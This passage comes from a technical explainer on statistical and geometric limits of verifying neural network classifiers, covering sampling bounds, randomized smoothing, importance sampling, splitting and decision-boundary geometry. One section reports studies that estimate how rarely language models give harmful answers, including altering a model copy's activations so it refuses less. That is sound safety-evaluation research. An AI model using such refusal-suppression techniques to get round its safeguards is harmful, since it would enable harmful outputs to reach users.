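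PROVERO saves samples by starting with tests that distinguish widely separated values of p. By its formula, a test that distinguishes p ≤ 0.15 from p > 0.25 takes about 870 samples at 99% confidence, while distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes 4.6 million. If the limit is 0.1 and p is 0.3, the 870-sample test is enough to conclude that p exceeds the limit. When a test is inconclusive, PROVERO halves the gap between the values and tests again. It divides δ by the largest number of tests it might run, which keeps the total chance of a wrong answer below δ. With p = 0.3, a limit of 0.1 and η = 0.001, it needed 4,246 samples.

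On networks that classify digits and photographs, the largest with about 50 million hidden units, PROVERO used 27, 74 or 687 times fewer samples than the 12 ln(1/δ)/η² calculation, depending on the settings. Compared with Hoeffding's requirement, it would be about 4.5, 12 and 115 times fewer. The largest saving was for a limit of 0.0001 and η = 0.001, where PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average. By PROVERO's formula for a single test, testing 0.0001 against 0.0011 directly would take only about 19,000. The saving therefore came from the low limit, where the observed share varies very little, and the preliminary tests increased the number of samples. Adapting helps when p is far from the limit, but when p is close to it, PROVERO still has to run the final test, which needs a number of samples that grows like 1/η² for a fixed θ.

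Baluta and colleagues also looked for the largest perturbation size at which the share of misclassified inputs stays below 0.001. Across images, this size had an average correlation of 0.86 with the size of the smallest successful perturbation found by a standard attack. The measure is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it does not bound the distance to the decision boundary.

### A certified radius from random noise

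Randomized smoothing does turn a probability into a guaranteed distance, but it does so by replacing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the top class has probability at least q > 1/2 under the noise, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a radius of

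R = σΦ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share q of the probability below it. The proof finds the worst case. Of all classifiers that give the top class probability q, the one most easily changed by moving the input has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, at distance σΦ⁻¹(q). Moving the input that far brings the probability down to one half.

The zero-failure rule limits the radius that sampling can certify. If all n noisy copies receive the same class, we can conclude only that q is at least α^(1/n), where α is the chance of error. With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, q is at least 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Even for a network that predicts one class everywhere, and so has no boundary, this test would certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

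Taking more samples increases the certified radius only slightly, because the tail of the normal curve falls so fast. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 samples, 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes 7 billion. Taking fewer samples also reduces the radius only slightly, since 10,000 still reach 3.2σ. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) gives 10,000 to 100,000 as the usual number of samples. Increasing σ allows a larger radius but blurs the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, taking 110 seconds per image.

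The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier's boundary and gives no information about the original network's. At (0.4, 0.4) in the running example, f is −0.2, so the network predicts the negative class. Noise with σ = 1 moves the input into the positive region about 54% of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts positive. The point therefore lies on the negative side of the original boundary but on the positive side of the smoothed one.

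### Sampling where violations are likely

Most of the samples in the rare-event calculations are wasted on inputs that satisfy the property. Importance sampling replaces the original distribution π with a proposal distribution ρ that produces more violations. To correct for the change, it counts each violation at x as π(x)/ρ(x) instead of 1. The expected average is still p, as long as ρ can produce every violation that π can.

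In the running example, we could draw inputs only from the small square where both coordinates run from 0.49 to 0.51. It contains the whole triangle of violations found in the large square, where both coordinates run from −0.5 to 0.51, and half of its inputs are violations. We would weight each sampled violation by 3.92 × 10^−4, the fraction of the large square's area that the small square covers. Estimating p to within 10% at 95% confidence would then take 384 samples instead of 1.96 million.

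We could choose that proposal because we already knew where the violations were. To see what happens when we know only some of them, add one hidden unit to the network:

f(x1, x2) + 100 ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 0.8).

This creates a second violating triangle in the opposite corner, near (−0.5, −0.5), and raises p from 0.02% to 1.79%. The small square doesn't include it, so the estimate remains 0.02%, about 90 times too low, with the same narrow margin of error. A common diagnostic checks whether a few samples have much larger weights than the rest, but here all the weights are equal, so it detects no problem. Yet 170 ordinary samples would have had a 95% chance of hitting the second triangle.

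Drawing a tenth of the inputs from the original distribution makes the estimator correct on average again. But with 384 samples in total, there is still about a 51% chance that none lands in the second triangle, and when one does, its large weight sharply raises the estimate. An estimator can therefore be wrong in most runs even if it is correct on average.

The number of input coordinates, which does not appear in the earlier formulas, also affects the variance of the weights. If coordinates are independent, the weight of an input is a product with one factor per coordinate. Suppose each factor averages 1 with a variance of 0.1. The product has a variance of about 1.6 for ten coordinates and about 10^32 for 784, the number of pixels in a standard digit image. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) rejects importance sampling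 for image networks because it scales poorly with the number of coordinates. A good proposal can avoid the problem by changing only the few directions that matter, but this requires finding those directions first.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Some of the strongest tests of importance sampling come from language models, whose developers want to know the probability of harmful answers that almost never occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) start from the same limitation, that n ordinary samples are of little use for probabilities below 1/n. They fixed the model's output rule and drew random inputs, as one would when testing a classifier. They tested small models with one to four layers, according to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center, where they did the work.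 The target outputs had probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, which the researchers had measured with far larger samples. With about 65,000 evaluations, ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero. Importance sampling gave the best estimates of the methods they compared.

For a fixed prompt, the randomness is in the model's choice of words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. One Llama model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples, the researchers altered the internal activations in a copy of the model so that it was less likely to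 refuse, and used the copy as the proposal. This matched the 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Angell and colleagues left requests out of that comparison if none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, so it cannot check their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10^−12. A proposal that missed the main way of producing a harmful answer could also give an estimate that small.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to 10^−9. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and limits the training when the importance weights become too uneven. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used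 for training. After training, 128 samples were enough for a rough estimate. On average across events with probabilities below 10^−7, 95% of runs came within a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. This is much better than an estimate of zero but far from a 10% margin, and the same accuracy isn't guaranteed for an event whose true probability is unknown.

### Approaching a violation in stages

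Multilevel splitting uses a score instead of a proposal. The score measures how close an input is to breaking the property, and for a classifier it can be the output f. The method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. On the square from −0.5 to 0.51, 10% of inputs have f above −0.43. Of those, 10% have f above −0.12, and of those, 10% have f above −0.025. Of the inputs that remain, 19.6% have f above 0. The probability that f is above 0 is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.196 = 1.96 × 10^−4, and a few hundred samples give a reasonable estimate of each factor.

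Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version, which works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the original distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 10% exceed, and discard the other inputs.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
5. Repeat from the second step until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

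If there are no violations, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

Splitting was tested on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion inputs took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172. On image networks, including one with about 2 million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare.

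The estimate is correct on average if the score varies continuously and the inputs at each level are a perfect random sample of all inputs that score above that level. Short random walks only approximate such a sample, because the copies stay near their starting points, and this can bias the estimate.

Splitting can also miss a violation by moving its samples towards the wrong peak of f. Suppose the square runs from −0.5 to 0.49, so that f peaks at −0.02 in the upper right corner without breaking the property, and a very steep extra unit creates a violating triangle with probability 10^−5 in the lower left. With 10,000 starting inputs, there is about a 90% chance that none lands in the triangle. If none does, the survivors gather in the upper right, and short steps cannot take them to the other corner because f is too low in between. The program then returns zero, although about 300,000 ordinary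 samples would have a 95% chance of hitting the triangle.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with one that explores a language model's answers by making small random changes guided by a score. For events with verified probabilities below about 10^−5, the random changes never reached an example. Any violation that splitting or importance sampling finds is a valid counterexample, but finding none with either method is much weaker evidence than finding none with ordinary sampling, where the zero-failure rule gives a valid upper bound on the probability of a violation.

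In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to prompts for 12 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They looked for prompts that cause extremely long answers and, in the ten open models, repetitive ones. Another language model's vocabulary defined the distribution of prompts, and changing that model substantially changed the probabilities. They therefore present the results as a comparison of models under common conditions, not as an estimate of how often real users would see the behaviour.

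### Extrapolating from ordinary samples

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates the probability of rare failures without needing to observe one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes it as a basis for certifying AI systems under safety regulations. RoMA draws random perturbations of one input and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any incorrect class. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises them to a chosen power, and checks again. If the scores pass, it calculates the probability of a failure from the tail of the fitted normal curve.

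Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% on the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. For language models given text with single-character typos, the scores often failed the normality test. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values in two cases, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

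Those comparisons don't show that RoMA can certify very rare failures. In aviation, the usual limit for catastrophic failures is 10^−9 per hour, and Levy and Perl adopt it in a worked scenario for automatic braking. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 10^−9. The largest of 10,000 samples is typically just under four standard deviations above the mean, so the data can't show whether the curve still fits at six. The normality test mainly checks the middle of the distribution, and a small violating region that no sample hit would not affect the test or the fitted curve.

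ARC tested a similar method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target output's score and the highest score. For probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, it was barely better than giving the same estimate every time. Extrapolation can still work when searching for examples fails. ARC's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given output. Importance sampling would find no such input, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of the probability.

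An extension called gRoMA runs RoMA on many random inputs of one class, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average. The inequality accounts for the random choice of inputs, but not for errors in the fitted curves. It is also far too weak for the aviation target, because a margin of 10^−9 at 99% confidence requires 2.6 × 10^18 inputs. At a millisecond each, these would take 84 million years, even if every RoMA run needed only one evaluation. Counting failures directly is much faster. If 4.6 billion independent samples contain no failure, p is below 10^−9 with 99% confidence, and testing that many samples takes 53 days at a millisecond each.

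## Why does a small error rate leave the boundary's position unknown?

Sampling can show that random inputs almost never fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but not how far away the boundary is. The violation probability is the fraction of the input distribution that lies beyond the boundary, while the robustness radius depends only on the boundary's nearest point. When a network has thousands of input dimensions, the boundary can be very close in one direction even though random inputs almost never cross it.

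### A nearby boundary that noise rarely crosses

If the boundary is flat, the probability of crossing it determines its distance. Suppose an input lies at distance r from a flat boundary, and we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are. The noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability

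p = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At r = 2σ this is 2.3%. At r = 5σ it is 2.9 × 10^−7, so we would need about 10 million noisy copies for a 95% chance of seeing one cross. In the running example, the point (0.5, −3) is 0.5 away from the vertical piece of the boundary and far from the other two, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives almost exactly this probability.

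The formula does not include the number of input dimensions, but that number affects how far the noise moves an input. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a flat boundary that 1% of noisy copies cross at σ = 0.1, so the boundary is 0.23 from the original input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original. In 3,072 dimensions, as in a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a typical copy is 5.54 away, but the boundary is still at 0.23. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of random changes of size 5.54 and wrong on a chosen change less than a twentieth as large.

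The boundary of a trained network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes one. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions. The largest differences were for an adversarially trained network, whose boundary was farther away than predicted.

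This agreement was observed in those networks, but the error rate alone allows almost any distance to the boundary. With 3,072 inputs, σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, all the errors could lie more than 5.7 from the image, since 1% of noisy copies land that far away. The error region could also include a thin spike that almost touches the image but adds practically nothing to the error rate. To get a distance of 0.23 from the error rate, we have to assume that the boundary is flat.

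### The limit that an error rate does set

An error rate does limit how far a typical noisy copy can be from the nearest error, whatever the boundary's shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction p < 1/2 of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. For a flat boundary, the median distance equals this limit. With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the limit is again 0.23, but it now applies to the median noisy copy instead of the original image.

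*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies the same effect on a problem where the correct answer is known for every input. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must tell which sphere an input is on. A ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere. By the zero-failure rule, its error rate on the inner sphere was below 3 × 10^−7 with 95% confidence.

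Yet an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The boundary looked almost perfect in random two-dimensional slices, but in a slice chosen to contain two errors the attack had found, the network misclassified the whole outer circle.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the input dimension. For n = 500 and μ = 3 × 10^−7, this limit is 0.22, so the measured average of 0.18 is not far below it. Doubling the limit would require an error rate of about 10^−23, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

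A simpler network in the same study shows how wrong the boundary can be when the error rate is tiny. Its hidden units square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly only if all 500 axes of the ellipsoid have lengths between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, and its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion, yet more than half of its axes had lengths outside this range. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the effects of axes that are too long and too short largely cancel out. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by moving the point along a single bad axis.

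The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the bound alone probably doesn't explain the errors near real images, because real data may have much more structure than a sphere.

### Close outputs, distant boundaries

Learning the network's output very accurately can also leave the boundary's position unknown. The functions 0.001x and 0.001x − 0.0005 differ by only 0.0005 at every x, but the first is zero at x = 0 and the second at x = 0.5. Any input between those two points gets a different class from each function.

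The output is so flat here that a small error in its value moves the zero a long way. Where the gradient has length s near the boundary, an error of ε in the output moves the boundary by about ε/s. In the running example, the gradient has length 1 or 1.414 along the boundary, so the same error of 0.0005 would move the boundary by at most 0.0005. Accurate outputs therefore locate the boundary well only where the output is steep enough, and sampling the outputs may not reveal where that is.

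### A bump that every query misses

A ReLU network can also have an entire piece of boundary in a place where nobody has looked. Suppose we add a narrow spike to the running example:

f(x1, x2) + 200 ReLU(0.01 − |x1 + 1| − |x2 + 0.99|).

The spike makes the output positive inside a small diamond centred on (−1, −0.99). The distance from (−1, −1) to the nearest boundary falls from 2 to 0.005. On the square from −2 to 2, the share of positive inputs rises from 46.875% to 46.8753%. Hitting the diamond with 95% probability would take about 960,000 random samples.

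Extra inputs make such a spike much harder to find. With d inputs, consider

g(x) = ReLU(h − Σ|x_i − c_i|) − h/2,

where the sum runs over all the coordinates. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has 2d + 1 of them. Far from c the output is −h/2. It is positive only where Σ|x_i − c_i| is less than h/2, a region whose volume is h^d/d!. For d = 10 and h = 0.1, the network has 21 ReLUs, and the region takes up 2.8 × 10^−17 of the unit cube. At a million random samples per second, a 95% chance of hitting it would take about 3,400 years. Its surface has 1,024 flat pieces, and without the bump the network would have no boundary at all.

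Choosing the inputs carefully doesn't solve the problem. We can divide the ten-dimensional unit cube into 10 billion small cubes of side 0.1, each with room for the positive region of one such bump. If an algorithm queries the labels of fewer than 10 billion points, at least one small cube contains none of them. If every label is negative, a network with a bump in that cube would have given the same labels as a network with no bump, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. Choosing each query based on the earlier labels doesn't help, because those labels are all the same.

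Randomising the queries doesn't help either. If the bump is in a cube picked at random from the 10 billion small cubes, a billion queries find it with probability at most 10%, because each query tests only one cube. Scores give somewhat more information than labels, since the output starts to rise before it becomes positive. To stay hidden from queries that return scores, the bump needs a cube of side 0.2, which leaves 5^10 (about 9.8 million) places for it. For a digit image with 784 pixel values, the corresponding counts are 10^784 for labels and 5^784 for scores.

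With two or more inputs, an isolated bump of this kind requires at least two hidden layers. A unit in the first hidden layer bends the output along an entire hyperplane, so one layer can't produce an output that is constant everywhere except in a small region. Most networks used in practice have at least two hidden layers.

### How many samples accuracy everywhere requires

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) formalizes the hidden bump as a theorem about how many samples are needed to reconstruct a network. The reconstruction must be uniformly accurate, meaning that its output is within ε of the network's at every input in the unit cube, not just on average.

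The theorem covers an algorithm that knows the network's architecture and a limit on its weights, but not the weights themselves. The network has d inputs, L layers including the output layer, at least two hidden layers, and up to 3d units per hidden layer. The algorithm may choose its queries adaptively or at random, and receives exact scores. If it works for every network of this kind, the number of samples m must satisfy

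m ≥ (Ω / (32dε))^d,

where Ω depends on the limit on the weights. Berner and colleagues also describe an algorithm that succeeds with at most (C/ε)^d samples, where C is a larger constant.

The lower bound comes from counting places for a bump, as above. Limiting the weights limits how steep the output can be, so a bump of width w can be at most some multiple of w high. If m samples leave room for a bump of width about m^(−1/d), the reconstruction can be wrong by an amount proportional to that width. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes a number of samples proportional to ε^(−d). The upper bound also relies on limited steepness. The algorithm samples the network on a grid and gives every other input the value of a nearby grid point.

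Their numerical example has 15 inputs, seven layers, a weight limit of c = 2 and an accuracy of ε = 1/1024. The table below shows the calculation for two ways of limiting the weights.

| Limit in each layer | Ω | C | Samples needed, at least | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight and bias at most c in size | c^L (3d)^(L−1) / 48 | d c^L (3d)^(L−1) | 10^160 | 10^243 |
| Squared weights sum to at most c², and likewise the biases | c^L / 24 | √d c^L | 7 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^85 |

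Berner and colleagues point out that the required number of samples can exceed the number of atoms in the universe, usually estimated at about 10^80. This holds under the looser limit, which lets the network's output reach billions, so an accuracy of 1/1024 is extremely demanding. Under the stricter limit, the lower bound falls to 7 × 10^15 samples, still far too many to draw in practice. If ε is larger than about 0.011, this stricter version of the bound requires less than one sample and so rules nothing out. The number of samples known to be necessary is also far below the number known to be sufficient, and Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is the best possible.

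The theorem concerns output values, but the same idea applies to labels if we subtract half the bump's height from the output, as in g above. The network then has a boundary around the bump if the bump is present and no boundary otherwise, and we can't tell which is the case from samples that miss the bump.

The problem is worse for labels than for numerical outputs. An algorithm that only needs outputs accurate to ε can ignore any bump lower than ε, so a limit on the weights makes a finite number of samples sufficient. But a bump of any height can change a label. The weights of g have size 1 no matter how small h is, so the positive region can be arbitrarily small even under a strict limit on the weights. In exact arithmetic, no fixed number of label queries can guarantee a reconstruction in which every true boundary point has a reconstructed one nearby. On a real computer, the spacing between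 representable numbers makes the required number of queries finite, but far too large to be practical.

Berner and colleagues ran 8,640 experiments to see whether spikes occur in networks that weren't designed to have them. They gave "teacher" networks random weights, sampled their outputs at 100 to 100,000 random inputs, and trained "student" networks on the results. The largest error over all inputs was clearly greater than the average error. In one case with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024 and the largest was 0.0027, because the teacher had narrow spikes between the sampled inputs. The experiments show that random networks can have spikes, but they don't test how the number of samples needed grows with the input dimension, because the networks had only one or three input dimensions.

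Like the hardness results for computation, the theorem is about the worst case. For every algorithm there is at least one network that it reconstructs badly, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether most networks are this hard to reconstruct. An algorithm that knows more about the network could do better. For example, if it knew that the output was a polynomial of degree less than m in one variable, m samples would be enough to determine it.

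### Why the average error is so much easier

An algorithm that misses the bump in g and labels every input negative is wrong on 2.8 × 10^−17 of the cube, which is an excellent result if only the share of wrong labels matters. A moderate number of samples can therefore be enough for a small average error, even when the network has many inputs, provided the main part of the boundary is reasonably simple.

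Petersen and Voigtlaender make this precise for correctly labeled samples in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks* (2021). They assume that a fixed number of boxes covers one of the classes, and that inside each box the boundary is the graph of a function giving one coordinate in terms of the others. This function must belong to the Barron class, which means it is a combination of waves where the sum of each wave's amplitude times its frequency stays below a fixed limit. Intuitively, the boundary varies mainly along a few directions.

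Under these assumptions, the best possible share of wrong labels after m samples shrinks like m^(−k), apart from logarithmic factors, with

k = 1 / (1 + 2d/(d + 2)).

The exponent k is 0.375 for 10 inputs and 0.334 for 784, and it never falls below 1/3, so halving the error takes at most about eight times as many samples for any number of inputs. For uniform accuracy, halving ε multiplies both of Berner and colleagues' bounds by 2^d, which is about 33,000 for 15 inputs.

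Deep networks can nearly reach this rate if training finds the network that best fits the samples. An earlier paper, *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender, 2022), guarantees a somewhat slower rate of about m^(−1/4) for ReLU networks with three hidden layers and uniformly distributed inputs, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples. The input dimension d affects this bound only through a factor that grows like a fixed power of d.

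For other input distributions, Caragea and colleagues assume that the probability of an input being within ε of the boundary shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε. They show that no useful rate is possible without this condition, since the distribution could put nearly all inputs right next to the boundary. Under the condition, a reconstruction that is close to the true boundary everywhere must have a small error rate, but one with a small error rate need not be close to it everywhere.

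Hidden bumps remain possible even when the boundary is regular in Petersen and Voigtlaender's sense. If two boxes meet at a flat face, the boundary can follow that face except for a smooth bulge into each box, and the two bulges together enclose an isolated region of the positive class. Shrinking the bulges by the same factor in all directions lowers the amplitudes of their component waves as fast as it raises the frequencies, so the Barron condition still holds however small the region becomes. A tiny region has almost no effect on the error rate, but an input beside it is very close to the boundary.

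### What attacks find in trained image classifiers

The distance from an image to a trained network's boundary has to be measured. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all correctly classified by their networks. For each image, an optimiser searched for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. It then repeated the search, each time at right angles to all the changes already found, until it had 50 directions.

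The researchers report how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. The next table gives their results as the number of images, out of 100, for which the optimiser found a boundary within a given distance. Both networks are ResNet-50s, and one had adversarial training.

| Distance | Ordinary training, closest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, closest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
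|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about one brightness level out of 255. Random noise of the same length would almost never cross a flat boundary 0.25 away. Even noise 11 times as long, with σ = 0.05, would cross it only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

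Ranking these two networks by error rate would put them in the wrong order for robustness. The ordinary network classified 95.25% of unaltered test images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 90.83%. But the adversarially trained network's boundary was much farther from most of the images. The optimiser found a boundary within 0.25 of 98 images for the ordinary network and of 12 for the adversarially trained one.

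Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random directions within the space spanned by the directions they had found, and located the boundary along each by repeated halving. They excluded any direction in which the boundary lay outside the range of valid pixel values, which left at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added more dimensions. They conclude that the boundary near an image is a broad surface rather than a set of isolated pockets. This is good evidence about the parts of the boundary that an optimiser can reach, but little evidence about hidden bumps, which give an optimiser nothing to follow.

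For the 50 images where curvature was measured, the boundary tended to bend away from the image in ordinary networks, and adversarial training made it flatter. These measurements used networks with a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces. The curvature results therefore describe networks similar to ReLU classifiers, not ReLU classifiers themselves.

### Measuring how much boundary there is

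Another approach is to estimate the boundary's size, which is its length in two dimensions and its area in three. Points within a small distance ε of the boundary form a thin layer on both sides of it, whose volume is about 2ε times the boundary's size. Sampling can estimate the share of inputs in that layer. Multiplying that share by the volume of the sampled region and dividing by 2ε gives approximately the boundary's size. In the running example, the boundary inside the square from −2 to 2 has length 2 + 1.414 + 2 = 5.414. The layer for ε = 0.01 covers about 0.68% of the square, so about 680 of 100,000 random inputs would fall in it.

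Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, apply this to ReLU networks that classify digits, clothing and small photographs. To decide whether an input is within ε of the boundary, they take one step of size ε in the direction given by the signs of the gradient and check whether the class changes. They trained ten networks at each setting of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They measured the boundary around the training images and around points where the class changes between two training images, using 100,000 samples for each measurement.

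For convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was generally smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, while the amount of boundary between classes usually rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On handwritten digits, for example, as dropout increased, the amount between classes fell with one training algorithm and rose with another. Burfitt and colleagues summarise their results for convolutional networks as an inverse relationship between boundary size and accuracy, but the measurements between classes don't fit that summary well.

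With 100,000 samples, the random error in these measurements is small. But one gradient step can fail to reach a boundary that is within ε, so the method tends to underestimate the layer's size. Burfitt and colleagues found that the gradient often vanished for inputs far from the training data, which makes the step fail completely. Even a perfect measurement would give only the amount of boundary in a region, not how close the boundary lies to a particular image.

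### Why an attack gives only an upper limit on distance

When an attack changes the predicted class, the distance it moved the input is an upper bound on the robustness radius. A closer boundary point may still exist in a direction the attack didn't search.

A photograph of a panda in the study by Ford and colleagues shows how much closer the boundary can be than the error rate suggests. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle", and the flat-boundary formula gave a distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" reached it at 0.189. An attack allowed to end in any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Someone who had used only the noise and the first attack would have overestimated the distance to the boundary by a factor of about eight or more.

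The sphere experiments show signs of the same error. Gilmer and colleagues proved a maximum for the average distance to the nearest misclassified point at a given error rate, but some of their networks appeared to exceed it slightly. They attribute this to noise in their estimates, which comes partly from PGD not always finding that point.

Gradient-based attacks are least reliable where the gradient is zero, as at (−0.1, −0.1) in the running example, because they have no direction to move in. The bump in g is hidden for the same reason, since the output is constant until the search is right beside the bump. Proving a lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires formal verification, no matter how many attacks fail.

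## How much do chosen queries gain over random ones?

Someone who sees only a network's labels can choose which inputs to query. Given one input from each class, they can locate a point on the boundary exponentially faster than with random sampling. Locating the whole boundary is harder. Chosen queries work well for this when the network has two input variables, and for some trained networks they can also recover the weights. But they don't help locate a part of the boundary that no query comes near.

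### Bisection

Bisection can narrow down a robustness radius with a verifier, and it also works with labels alone. If a network gives two inputs different labels, at least one boundary point lies on the segment between them, and the midpoint's label shows which half must contain one. Each query halves the segment, so k queries reduce it to 2^−k of its original length, or about a millionth after 20 queries.

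In the running example, (0, 0) is negative and (2, 1) is positive. The segment between them has length 2.24 and crosses the boundary at (0.667, 0.333). Twenty bisection queries leave an interval of length 0.000002 around that point. On the square from −2 to 2, only about one random point in 700,000 lies that close to the boundary, and we can't tell from its label that it does. To match bisection, we would need two random points with opposite labels within 0.000002 of each other. We would have to draw about 2.7 billion points to expect one such pair.

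Bisection searches a one-dimensional segment between two inputs of different classes, so the number of queries it needs per boundary point doesn't grow with the input dimension. But it can't begin until random queries have found an input in each class, which typically takes about a million queries if one class has probability one in a million.

Bisection also finds only one crossing per segment. It can't start if both ends of the segment have the same label, even if the boundary crosses the segment twice, as in the ExactLine example. Like an attack, it gives only an upper bound on an input's robustness radius.

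### Following a boundary in two dimensions

*Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues, 2025) uses bisection to start a walk along the boundary. Its algorithm, EDGE, bisects until it has two points less than ε apart with opposite labels. It then queries a third point at distance ε from both. One of the first two points must have the opposite label to the third, so the boundary also passes between that pair. Repeating this step moves the pair along the boundary, and every point queried on the way is within ε of it.

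The number of queries EDGE needs grows like L/ε for a boundary of length L, while a grid with spacing ε over an a × b rectangle needs about ab/ε². On one curved test boundary, EDGE used 973 queries at ε = 0.1 and the grid used 14,641. At ε = 0.05, EDGE used 1,948 and the grid 58,081, with almost equal accuracy. Goutham and colleagues also tried a method that repeatedly fits a classifier and queries points on its predicted boundary. With the same 973 queries, its average error was about eight times EDGE's. In a practical test, EDGE mapped which outputs of two renewable generators a small power grid could absorb, using 282 points for a tolerance of 0.1 megawatts and 2,866 for 0.01.

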